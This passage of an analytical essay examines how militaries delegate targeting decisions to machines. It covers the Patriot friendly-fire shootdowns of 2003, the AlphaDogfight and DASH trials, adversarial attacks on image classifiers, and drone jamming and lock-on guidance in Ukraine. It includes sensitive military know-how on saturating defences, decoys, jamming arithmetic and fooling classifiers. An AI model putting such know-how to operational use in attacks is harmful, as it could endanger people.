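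Ship and air defence is an unusually simple targeting task. In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, Sauer (2016) points out that weapons such as Phalanx sit on ships or trailers, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat preprogrammed actions within tight limits. A fast object heading straight for a warship is rarely harmless. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban on autonomous weapons, has written that such systems seem to remain under meaningful human control.

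### How people and machines divide the work

Phalanx covers only the few kilometres around a ship. Aegis, the US Navy's larger air-defence system, and Patriot, the Army's land-based system, guide missiles over much longer distances. All three have an automatic mode in which people set the limits beforehand and can intervene afterwards.

| Automatic mode | What people set in advance | What the machine does | How an operator can stop it |
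|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Narrow limits on what it may attack, and when the mode is on | Searches, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks the result | Aborts the attack, if there is time |
| Aegis ("Auto-Special") | The parameters a threat must meet, and when the mode is on | Selects threats that meet them and launches missiles | Halts the engagement |
| Patriot | The criteria for each class of threat, and when the mode is on | Classifies the target and launches missiles | Halts the engagement or aborts the missile in flight |

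Aegis crews can also delegate individual tasks to the computer by switching on separate rules, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from a research centre at Georgetown University. One rule sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query by radio to every aircraft in a given area, to which friendly aircraft should reply with a code. Another labels each radar contact friendly, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, course and IFF reply. In "Auto SM" mode, the computer picks out threats and a sailor fires, while the computer itself fires only in "Auto-Special" mode.

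Patriot has a similar semi-automatic mode, in which it recommends targets and a soldier must approve each shot, but its automatic mode is almost all or nothing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, complains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence the computer's reasoning. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an early American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where it had little chance of hitting an airliner or friendly jet by mistake. That risk is greater for Patriot, which works in much more crowded skies.

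Official descriptions of these weapons can make the human role sound larger than it is. A British defence minister told Parliament in 2014 that with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Yet Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to Parliament describes an automatic mode that engages missiles without immediate human supervision and can reportedly track six targets at once. The two accounts are consistent if switching on this mode counts as authorising release, but then the operator is authorising fire at whatever later meets the system's criteria, without having seen any of the targets.

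### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first, described in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. As the pilot began his descent, the Tornado's flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's IFF had lost power without warning the airmen. The soldiers fired in self-defence and killed both men.

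The soldiers had about a minute to decide, three times as long as the officer in the time budget needs. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but in this case a faster decision was worse even for their own side.

The board also blamed criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when they could have been based on the known Iraqi threat. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Central Command's investigation, summarised in DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that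 the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

After this accident, commanders told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that they could leave automatic mode on without the system firing. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to interference between radars. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare them, according to Hawley, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

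Central Command gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), its summary said that two batteries and the command post had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that the command post had ordered the launch. Each report made the others seem more credible, although two radars of the same type can easily make the same mistake. In Hawley's account nobody decided to fire, whereas in Central Command's a person decided to fire because of a false classification. Central Command also said no discipline was warranted, while Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer.

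In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew itself decided to fire, and CSET notes that Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents. The shootings are therefore partly evidence about delegating target identification to machines. If the person who approves the shot has no independent information, this can cause the same accidents as delegating the decision to fire.

### What the accidents cost

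Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two hit friendly aircraft, and the other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of those nine successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine Iraqi missiles caused damage or deaths.

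The share was 18 per cent partly because Iraq fired only nine missiles. Had it fired 900, and had Patriot engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The Board noted that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", as a heavy missile attack would require, but that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

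In the delegation game, these deaths count toward *c*, the cost a side bears from accidents with its own machines, and Iraq bore none of it. Two of the three dead were British, so a delegation decision can also harm an ally that didn't make it.

After the second accidental shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, but if they had, the coalition would have faced them with its fastest defence held back.

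Much of this was foreseeable. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's later study, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to a July 2003 Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills operators needed to track aircraft.

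The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better IFF, and better links between air-defence systems. The British board's reviewer wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By Hawley's account, the Army added checks to the chain of command and taught crews to question the computer, but it did not lengthen training much. Similar mistakes occurred in later tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that in 2016 the Army was still testing new software intended partly to improve identification.

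People also make terrible mistakes when they don't delegate the decision to fire to a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. CSET reports that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, puts more of the blame on choices made during the software's development, arguing that they set the users up to fail.

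The relevant *c* is the difference between the accidents with delegation and those that would happen without it. Three deaths in one case and nearly 300 in another don't show which is larger, because nobody knows how often each kind of crew would make such a mistake under the same conditions. But the Patriot record is evidence against *c* being zero.

### Saturation, decoys and cheap drones

An attacker who cannot outpace an automatic defence can try to saturate it by giving it too many targets. Hawley regards saturation as the best reason for automation, since people judging dozens of missiles could be overwhelmed. It is also the obvious countermeasure to automation, because an automated defence still has limited range and ammunition.

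The Phalanx gun carries 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute, so it can fire for about 21 seconds. Suppose it needs three seconds of fire to stop each missile and can hit missiles only within two kilometres of the ship. It has enough ammunition for six missiles, but a missile at 300 metres a second crosses those two kilometres in less than seven seconds, so the gun can stop only two of ten that arrive together. A faster computer would hardly help. The ship would need more guns, or longer-range interceptors to shoot down some of the missiles earlier.

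Decoys exploit the criteria that people set in advance. An enemy could build cheap decoys that meet Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, as the Tornado did by accident. Narrower criteria would waste fewer interceptors and endanger fewer friendly pilots, but they would make it easier for an unfamiliar missile to get through. A human operator faces the same trade-off, but can change their mind during an attack if they notice that many of the apparent missiles are behaving oddly.

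Cheap drones use up the defender's money and ammunition. If an interceptor costs $1 million and a drone $50,000, an attacker can buy twenty drones for the price of one interceptor. The defender can then shoot down every drone and still run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones. Ukraine has tried to solve this problem with cheap interceptor drones. Systems designed for faster targets can also have trouble with small, slow drones. Bode and Watts cite media reports that Russian-made Pantsir air-defence systems in Libya struggled to stop such drones and that some of the systems were destroyed.

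Slow drones give people more time, though. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes ten minutes to cover 30 kilometres. With 40 seconds set aside for the interceptor, one officer could judge 28 drones at 20 seconds each. The officer becomes the bottleneck only if the drones are very numerous or the radar detects them late. At a detection range of five kilometres, the officer is back to 100 seconds.

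A mixed attack can also do harm without hitting anything. In December 2024, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the group of warships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. That night, one of the group's own cruisers, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected safely, Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the mistakes to several factors and says the volley, which came earlier than expected, added to the stress on crews and equipment. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, by the time commanders saw what was about to happen, it was too late to use "Bittersweet", the US Navy's code word for suspected friendly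 fire.

### Why a faster shield gives no first-mover victory

Close-in defence supports the first part of the claim, because waiting for a human decision slows the response and removing that step can save a ship. Many countries have therefore delegated the decision to fire to machines, and nearly all substantial militaries have some form of air defence. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021), a web summary of Bode and Watts's study, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems, though not all of those systems have an automatic mode.

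But automating first brings little advantage over a rival. In the delegation game, a side gains *a* only while its rival is slower, and loses that gain when the rival catches up. By contrast, if a defensive gun saves its owner *g* in each period, the owner gains *g* − *c* whether or not the rival has a similar gun. The rival's gun will stop more of the owner's missiles, but it does not change how many of the rival's missiles the owner's gun stops. Each side has a good reason to automate as soon as *g* exceeds *c*, and neither has to hurry for fear that the other will do it first.

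The 2003 invasion also gives little support to the idea that such a lead decides wars. Patriot protected the areas it covered, but Iraq threatened them with only nine ballistic missiles, while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties. Baghdad fell a week after the F/A-18 shooting, when the Patriots were already under tight restrictions. Those restrictions might have been disastrous if Iraq had had hundreds of missiles, so the invasion is weak evidence about a war between more equal sides.

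Better air defences can also make attacking safer. The Truman group had launched its first strikes on Yemen hours before the Houthi volley, and it could operate there partly because its escorts could shoot down what the Houthis fired back. Bode and Watts note that land-based air defences are central to Chinese and Russian plans for keeping Western forces at a distance. A state could use the same defences to protect territory it had just seized.

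The danger is greatest when missile defences are combined with a first strike. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its rival's defences can stop 20. If the country fires them all first, 80 get through. If the rival strikes first and destroys 85 on the ground, its defences can stop the remaining 15. Defences too weak to stop a full attack may therefore be good enough to stop retaliation. Washington and Moscow limited missile defences by treaty in the 1970s, and the United States gave up its Safeguard system as part of that bargain.

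The software can also move from defence to attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot together with radar-hunting drones like the Harpy as weapons that can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger each time. Sauer adds the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile and the British Brimstone, which can choose their targets near the end of their flight.

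Defensive firing software is easier to copy than to make reliable in a new role. Patriot's designers reused logic from one missile defence in another, and even that change exposed the system to aircraft it could not reliably tell from missiles. A ship's gun can identify a missile by its path towards the ship, but an attacking swarm would have to search for its targets among trucks, houses and people, usually without such a cue. The swarm might keep the speed advantage, but probably not the low error rate that makes a ship's gun acceptable.

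## Simulated dogfights and battle-management trials

The US armed forces have tested machines against their own pilots and planners to see how well the machines do at tasks harder than ship defence. A trial can measure a speed advantage more precisely than a war can, but its designers choose the rules, which can favour one side.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

A dogfight is a close-range fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) chose eight teams to write agents, programs that each flew a simulated F-16 fighter. The agents fought one another in August 2020. The winner, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, then beat a human pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pilot, call sign Banger, was a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons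 Instructor Course.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the trials' rules and Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide projecting from its nose. The damage rate rose from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw. There were no bullets that could miss or run out, so a pilot or agent only had to keep the nose pointed at the target.

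Machines are very good at aiming. Two aircraft flying toward each other, each at 400 knots, close at about 1,350 feet a second and cross the whole damage zone in under two seconds. The simulator accepted new control inputs 50 times a second, so an agent could correct its aim about 90 times in one pass, while a pilot who takes a quarter of a second to react could do so about seven times.

Heron's agent relied on this kind of pass. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, it turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last possible moment. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, attributes the win over Banger to quick kills at the merge, where the two aircraft meet.

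Fighter pilots don't typically take head-on gun shots, which are hard to execute, according to GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech that had entered its own agent. Potomac Officers Club's *Heron Systems' AI Algorithm Tops DARPA's Virtual Aerial Combat Competition* reported that Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commented on the trials, likewise said the agent took shots DARPA would not attempt in training. Practising such a pass in a real jet risks a collision, which would be harmless in a simulator. Part of Heron's margin may therefore have come from tactics that pilots avoid for safety. A person flying a drone by remote control could use the same tactics, although radio delays would make aiming harder.

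The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's position, speed and orientation without sensor error. DeMay and colleagues call this "perfect state information" and count it among the contest's unrealistic features. Banger's virtual-reality headset displayed markers meant to give him equivalent information, but he still had to read them. GTRI also notes that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality.

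Five fights are a small sample, since a pilot with a 45 per cent chance of winning each fight would lose all five one time in twenty. But Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the same instructor course 5–0. Pilots with about a 26 per cent chance of winning each fight would lose ten in a row about as often. Under these rules, the best agents were probably much better than expert pilots.

However, the contest hardly tested the decision to fire, because the only other aircraft was always an enemy. The agent's advantage was in flying and aiming, which an air force could automate while still requiring a pilot to authorise the attack.

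### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16. These agents and others from a separate Air Force programme made twelve test flights against simulated opponents in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). A safety pilot was on board and the weapons were simulated. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator's results.

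In 2023 the X-62A flew in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first in-air dogfight test between an AI-flown and a human-flown F-16. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. But the Air Force didn't say who won, as Kaye noted in *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*. The flights are good evidence that an agent can fly a real fighter in a mock dogfight, but they provide no public measure of its advantage over a human pilot.

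Johns Hopkins APL reported that in a later demonstration, on 2 May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft while the software controlled it.

By September 2025 the Air Force had a programme for drone wingmen, unmanned aircraft that accompany piloted fighters. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) includes photographs of two entrants, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, on display at a conference that month. A drone wingman can fly itself even if a person must authorise it to fire.

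### What a head start is worth in a duel

The value of a few seconds in a fight depends on how long the fight lasts and how much accuracy the faster side gives up. Suppose two aircraft, A and B, are trying to destroy each other and succeed at constant rates of *k* and *m* per second, respectively. If *k* is 0.1, A needs ten seconds on average, and the probability that it has not succeeded after *t* seconds is e^(−*kt*). If both start together, A wins with probability *k*/(*k* + *m*), which is one half when the rates are equal.

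Now suppose that A can fire for *h* seconds before B can respond. B wins only if it survives the head start, which has probability e^(−*kh*), and then wins the fight that follows, which has probability *m*/(*k* + *m*). A's chance of winning is therefore

1 − e^(−*kh*) × *m*/(*k* + *m*)

With both kill rates at 0.1, a five-second head start raises A's chance from 50 to about 70 per cent. But if A gained those seconds by skipping checks, and this halves its kill rate to 0.05, its chance falls to about 48 per cent. A's chance is back at 50 per cent when skipping checks cuts its kill rate by about 47 per cent.

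The same five seconds are worth much less in a slower fight:

| B's average time to a kill | A's chance with a five-second head start and B's kill rate | A's chance with the head start and half B's kill rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 70% | 48% |
| 1 minute | 54% | 36% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 34% |

Greater numbers can also offset a 70 per cent chance of winning each duel. Aircraft with that chance destroy an average of 2.3 opponents for each one lost. If every winner could fight on undamaged with the same head start, 100 such aircraft would on average destroy about 233 opponents before the last of them was lost, so an enemy with 300 could still win.

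The formula assumes that the kill rates are constant, so neither side improves its aim or runs out of ammunition. It also assumes that neither side can flee and that a kill takes effect at once. In reality, an aircraft may already have launched a missile when it is hit, and both aircraft may be destroyed. Head-on gun passes are especially likely to destroy both, which makes them more attractive for a cheap drone than for a crewed fighter. The formula also includes the delay only once, but an officer who must approve every shot slows the whole fight, which lowers *m* as well.

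### Battle management in the DASH experiments

Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces, such as by choosing which aircraft should strike a target and which should support it. In 2025 the US Air Force tested software for this work in three experiments in Las Vegas, each called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). A larger round in May 2026, called MASH, linked several of the tools. In all four, the software recommended actions and people made the final decision, so none of them tested letting the software decide.

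Nearly all the published results come from the Air Force or its parent department, the Department of War. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers the first round, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) covers the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) covers the third. Henley works in Air Force public affairs, and most of her figures come from the colonels in charge of the experiments.

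| Round | Task | Teams building software | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | 5 | Decisions seven times as fast with the software | Three times as many valid solutions; error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 7 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Officially similar to people's, but some plans unworkable |
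| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce full courses of action | 7 | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, against 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 7 | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one captain's account | No figures released at first |

In DASH 1, battle managers worked through a scenario without the software and then a similar one with it. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice, although practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times as fast.

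Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference in speed in DASH 2 from remarks by Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme. Claude also said that some of the machine's plans were not viable. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that one plan proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. The official report rated the software as accurate as people, but mentioned one case in which only 70 per cent of its recommendations were valid and said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

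Errors like these are subtle, so someone has to check the plans. If an officer needs a minute to check each one, producing and checking ten plans takes just over ten minutes, or about a minute per plan. The human staff took more than five minutes per plan, so the 400-fold speed advantage shrinks to about fivefold, even if the staff's own plans need no checking. Two of the companies also produced more than 6,000 solutions each for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is far more than a commander could read.

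DASH 3 produced the most impressive result, since the best tool was faster and more accurate than people. But this result compared the best of several tools with the human participants in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, gave other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The participants had one hour to solve problems outside their normal training, using unfamiliar data and about 20 pages of background documents. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The makers of the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and briefing so that the software could read them. People also had to add the effects of weather to the scenario by hand.

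The official figures for DASH 3 don't quite agree either. A cut from 19 minutes to under one is a reduction of about 95 per cent, but Ohlund described the tools as "up to 90% faster". Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, though she may well have meant a different tool from the one that scored 97 per cent.

According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If each step took 19 minutes, the process would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to one minute would save 18 minutes, or about 7 per cent.

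MASH went further by linking three of the steps. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reported a captain's account that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before, and could complete five or six in the same time with the software. That is a large gain, but it is far short of 400-fold and is one participant's estimate after a week of practice. Linking tools can also compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time. Analysis of the data was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) covered the experiment.

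### Deception and mistaken identity

In both the dogfights and the planning trials, nobody tried to corrupt the information the software received. An enemy would try to deceive the software's sensors, and neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern image recognition, can be deceived in ways that people can't.

An image classifier uses the brightness of each pixel to calculate a score for each possible label, and picks the label with the highest score. An attacker with a copy of the network can work out whether brightening or darkening a given pixel would raise the score of the wrong label. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. Suppose each change raises the score by only 0.0001. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the changes add up to about 1, which may be enough to change the label from "tank" to "bus", although a person would notice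 no difference in the image.

An enemy in the field could paint a pattern on a vehicle to fool a classifier, but can't edit the pixels inside a camera. Painting a pattern that works is harder than editing pixels, because it has to work from different angles and distances and in different light. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) reproduces an example of a person fooling a classifier by wearing a printed picture. The paper makes an argument about future weapons and reports no test of a military system.

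Feldman and colleagues worry most about shared software. Developers often adapt a large public model to a new task by retraining only a small part of it, so any weaknesses in the original probably remain. An enemy could download the original and search for inputs that cause mistakes. If a whole force uses the same model, one such input could work against all of it. They recommend using several different models and revising them regularly, which would also make the force more expensive to build and maintain.

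Pope and colleagues found that Lockheed's dogfighting agent behaved slightly differently on different graphics chips, apparently because the chips rounded numbers differently. The differences were about a millionth in size, but the agent acted 50 times a second and they accumulated, sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team fixed the problem by training the agent on numbers with fewer decimal places. An enemy deliberately looking for such weaknesses would probably find worse ones. In the duel above, a disguise that halved A's kill rate would be enough to cancel its five-second head start.

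The trials also left out most of the problem of telling enemies from civilians. The software in DASH 1 had to determine which actions were permissible, but the weapon-matching task in DASH 2 started from targets that someone had already identified. Identification is difficult partly because civilians usually outnumber fighters. If an area contains 10 military trucks and 990 civilian ones, a classifier that is right about 95 per cent of each will label about 59 trucks as military, of which about 50 will be civilian. A faster classifier would make the same mistakes sooner. The same problem affects software that draws up target lists in war, as in Gaza and Iran.

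### The size of the lead and how long it might last

The trials are fairly strong evidence that machines can be much faster than people at narrow tasks. The best agents beat expert pilots in every reported fight under the AlphaDogfight rules, and planning software was several times faster than people even when a team had to complete a whole tasking. In the delegation game, these results are relevant to *a*, the gain per period from being ahead, but they probably overestimate it because the software had clean data and the DASH experiments counted plans, not targets hit or battles won.

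These tests can't show how long a lead would last, because the other side had no chance to catch up. DASH compared people and software on the same problems, with no rival army building its own software. Banger had five fights and no software to help him. Even so, he began to adapt. In the last fight, he survived the early passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane in which the two aircraft were turning, but still lost. With a month to study recordings of the agent, he might have found a better tactic.

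The competition between the companies gives a better idea of how fast a rival could respond. It began in September 2019, and within eleven months at least two teams had agents that could beat an expert pilot 5–0. The organisers gave the teams practice opponents, and Lockheed trained its agent against 30 others, some of which imitated its competitors' agents. The parts of the agent that did the flying took up to a month to train, and the part that chose between them took up to a week. A rival with a good simulator and a captured copy of an enemy's software might therefore learn to counter it within weeks.

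A foreign air force would have a harder time catching up than DARPA's eight teams, which were all given the same simulator. It would have to build its own, learn how the enemy's agent flies, and make its software work in real aircraft, as the X-62A team had to. In the delegation game, if a period is a month, moving first isn't worthwhile against a rival that can catch up in a month but is well worthwhile against one that needs a year. A rival could plausibly match software alone in a month, while matching a fleet of new aircraft would plausibly take a year or more. An enemy already at war, as in Ukraine, also has much stronger reasons to hurry than a contractor preparing for a demonstration.

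## Drones in Ukraine and how quickly each advance is countered

In Ukraine, unlike in the American trials, a real enemy responds to every improvement. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, each army has repeatedly changed its drones because the other found a way to stop them. Software has taken over part of the pilot's work, mainly because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and much less because human judgment is slow.

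### How jamming stops a piloted drone

Most small attack drones in the war are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show live video from the drone's camera and steers until the drone hits its target and explodes. One radio link carries commands to the drone and another carries the video back.

A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so its receiver can't pick out the pilot's commands. The defender gains an advantage as the drone nears the target, because a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose a pilot five kilometres from the drone transmits at 1 watt, and a 10-watt jammer stands next to the target. When the drone is 200 metres from the target, the noise reaching it is about 6,250 times as strong as the commands. At 90 kilometres an hour, the drone must fly the remaining eight seconds without the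 pilot's control.

Pilots can respond by changing frequency. A jammer that has to cover 100 channels with the same 10 watts puts only a tenth of a watt on each, so the drone can get about ten times closer before the noise drowns out the commands. The defender can then buy a stronger jammer, or one that finds the channel in use and concentrates its power there.

Russia uses portable jammers to protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger jammers with their own generators to disrupt much wider areas, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said Ukraine's jammers also interfere with its own drones.

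A pilot can lose the link without any jamming, because a drone that descends behind a hill or building loses radio contact. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds, and a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time. Speed matters here, but the delay comes from the radio equipment, so a faster decision by the pilot wouldn't remove it.

### Locking on to a target and choosing one

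Machine vision is software that recognises or follows objects in a camera's picture. These drones most often use it to complete an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen.

CSIS describes how this works in the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission, which stops anyone who captures the drone from using its targeting function. He then flies towards the target area while the screen shows how strong the signal is compared with the noise. If he meets jamming, he switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through. Once he sees a target, he marks it and activates the lock-on. The software follows the marked point from one video frame to the next and steers towards it without further commands. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards the thinnest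 part of a tank's armour.

The NZ Herald described a demonstration outside Kyiv in which Oleksii Babenko, the head of the drone company Vyriy, rode a motorcycle down a dirt path while a drone that had locked on to him followed him on its own. The software had to track Babenko but not determine whether he was a soldier.

A drone that chooses its own target has a harder task. Before launch, people load a route, pictures of the terrain below it, and software trained to recognise certain kinds of object. The drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with the pictures. When it reaches the area, it searches each video frame for those kinds of object, selects one and dives at it, without anyone having seen that particular object first.

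The army has delegated the engagement decision only in the second case. In the first, a person makes it, even though nobody controls the drone in its last seconds. The Russian magazine Expert makes the same distinction between guiding a drone to an object and deciding what to attack.

A fault can blur the distinction between targets chosen by an operator and targets chosen by software. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet-3, a Russian drone that circles until it finds something to attack, locked on to an armoured vehicle its operator had chosen, but its software steered it into a pile of debris at the last moment. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cites the footage in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), its review of both sides' efforts.

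### What machine guidance does to hit rates

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15 per cent, and that even highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. These figures are the nearest thing to field data. CSIS says autonomous navigation raises the rate from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent, which it calls a three- to fourfold improvement. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the improvement would be fivefold. Compared with the 40 per cent midpoint for highly skilled pilots, it would be less than twofold.

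The study also reports that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which fits the higher rate. At a 12 per cent success rate, a unit uses about eight drones per hit on average, and at 75 per cent it uses 1.3. But the study drew on interviews with military officials and manufacturers, which can't separate the effect of the software from that of better crews or easier targets. CSIS also notes that operators accept a hit within a "reasonable" radius, so a successful strike on a tank may not destroy it.

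The company behind ZIR, a guidance kit about the size of a bar of soap, says it detects targets a kilometre away and can hit vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers credit the VGI-9 with hits on targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

Another Ukrainian manufacturer, who had tested such drones for almost two years, said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked only moderately well on the small drones used at the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres and that the software had trouble following moving ones. It was also hard to get a quadcopter within range of a target, although guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances. His account deserves more weight than the advertised ranges because he was criticising a product he was trying to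 make.

Lock-on guidance can be worth buying even if its makers exaggerate its benefits. If an FPV drone costs $500 and a guidance kit adds $300, an ordinary pilot who hits 12 per cent of the time spends about $4,200 per hit without the kit. The kit lowers that cost if it raises the hit rate above 19 per cent. For a pilot who already hits 40 per cent of the time, the rate has to rise above 64 per cent. The kits therefore help average pilots most. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

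These figures show the benefit of surviving jamming and aiming better, not the effect of letting the machine choose targets. An army can get that benefit while its pilots still pick every target.

### Moves and responses since 2022

In 2022 Russian jamming quickly exposed the weakness of drones that used fixed frequencies. The American company Skydio had designed its X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan met little jamming. In Ukraine, jamming cut the X2's links and badly damaged the company's reputation. According to CSIS, Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. Skydio's response therefore took up to two years, although a small Ukrainian workshop could change a drone's radio much sooner.

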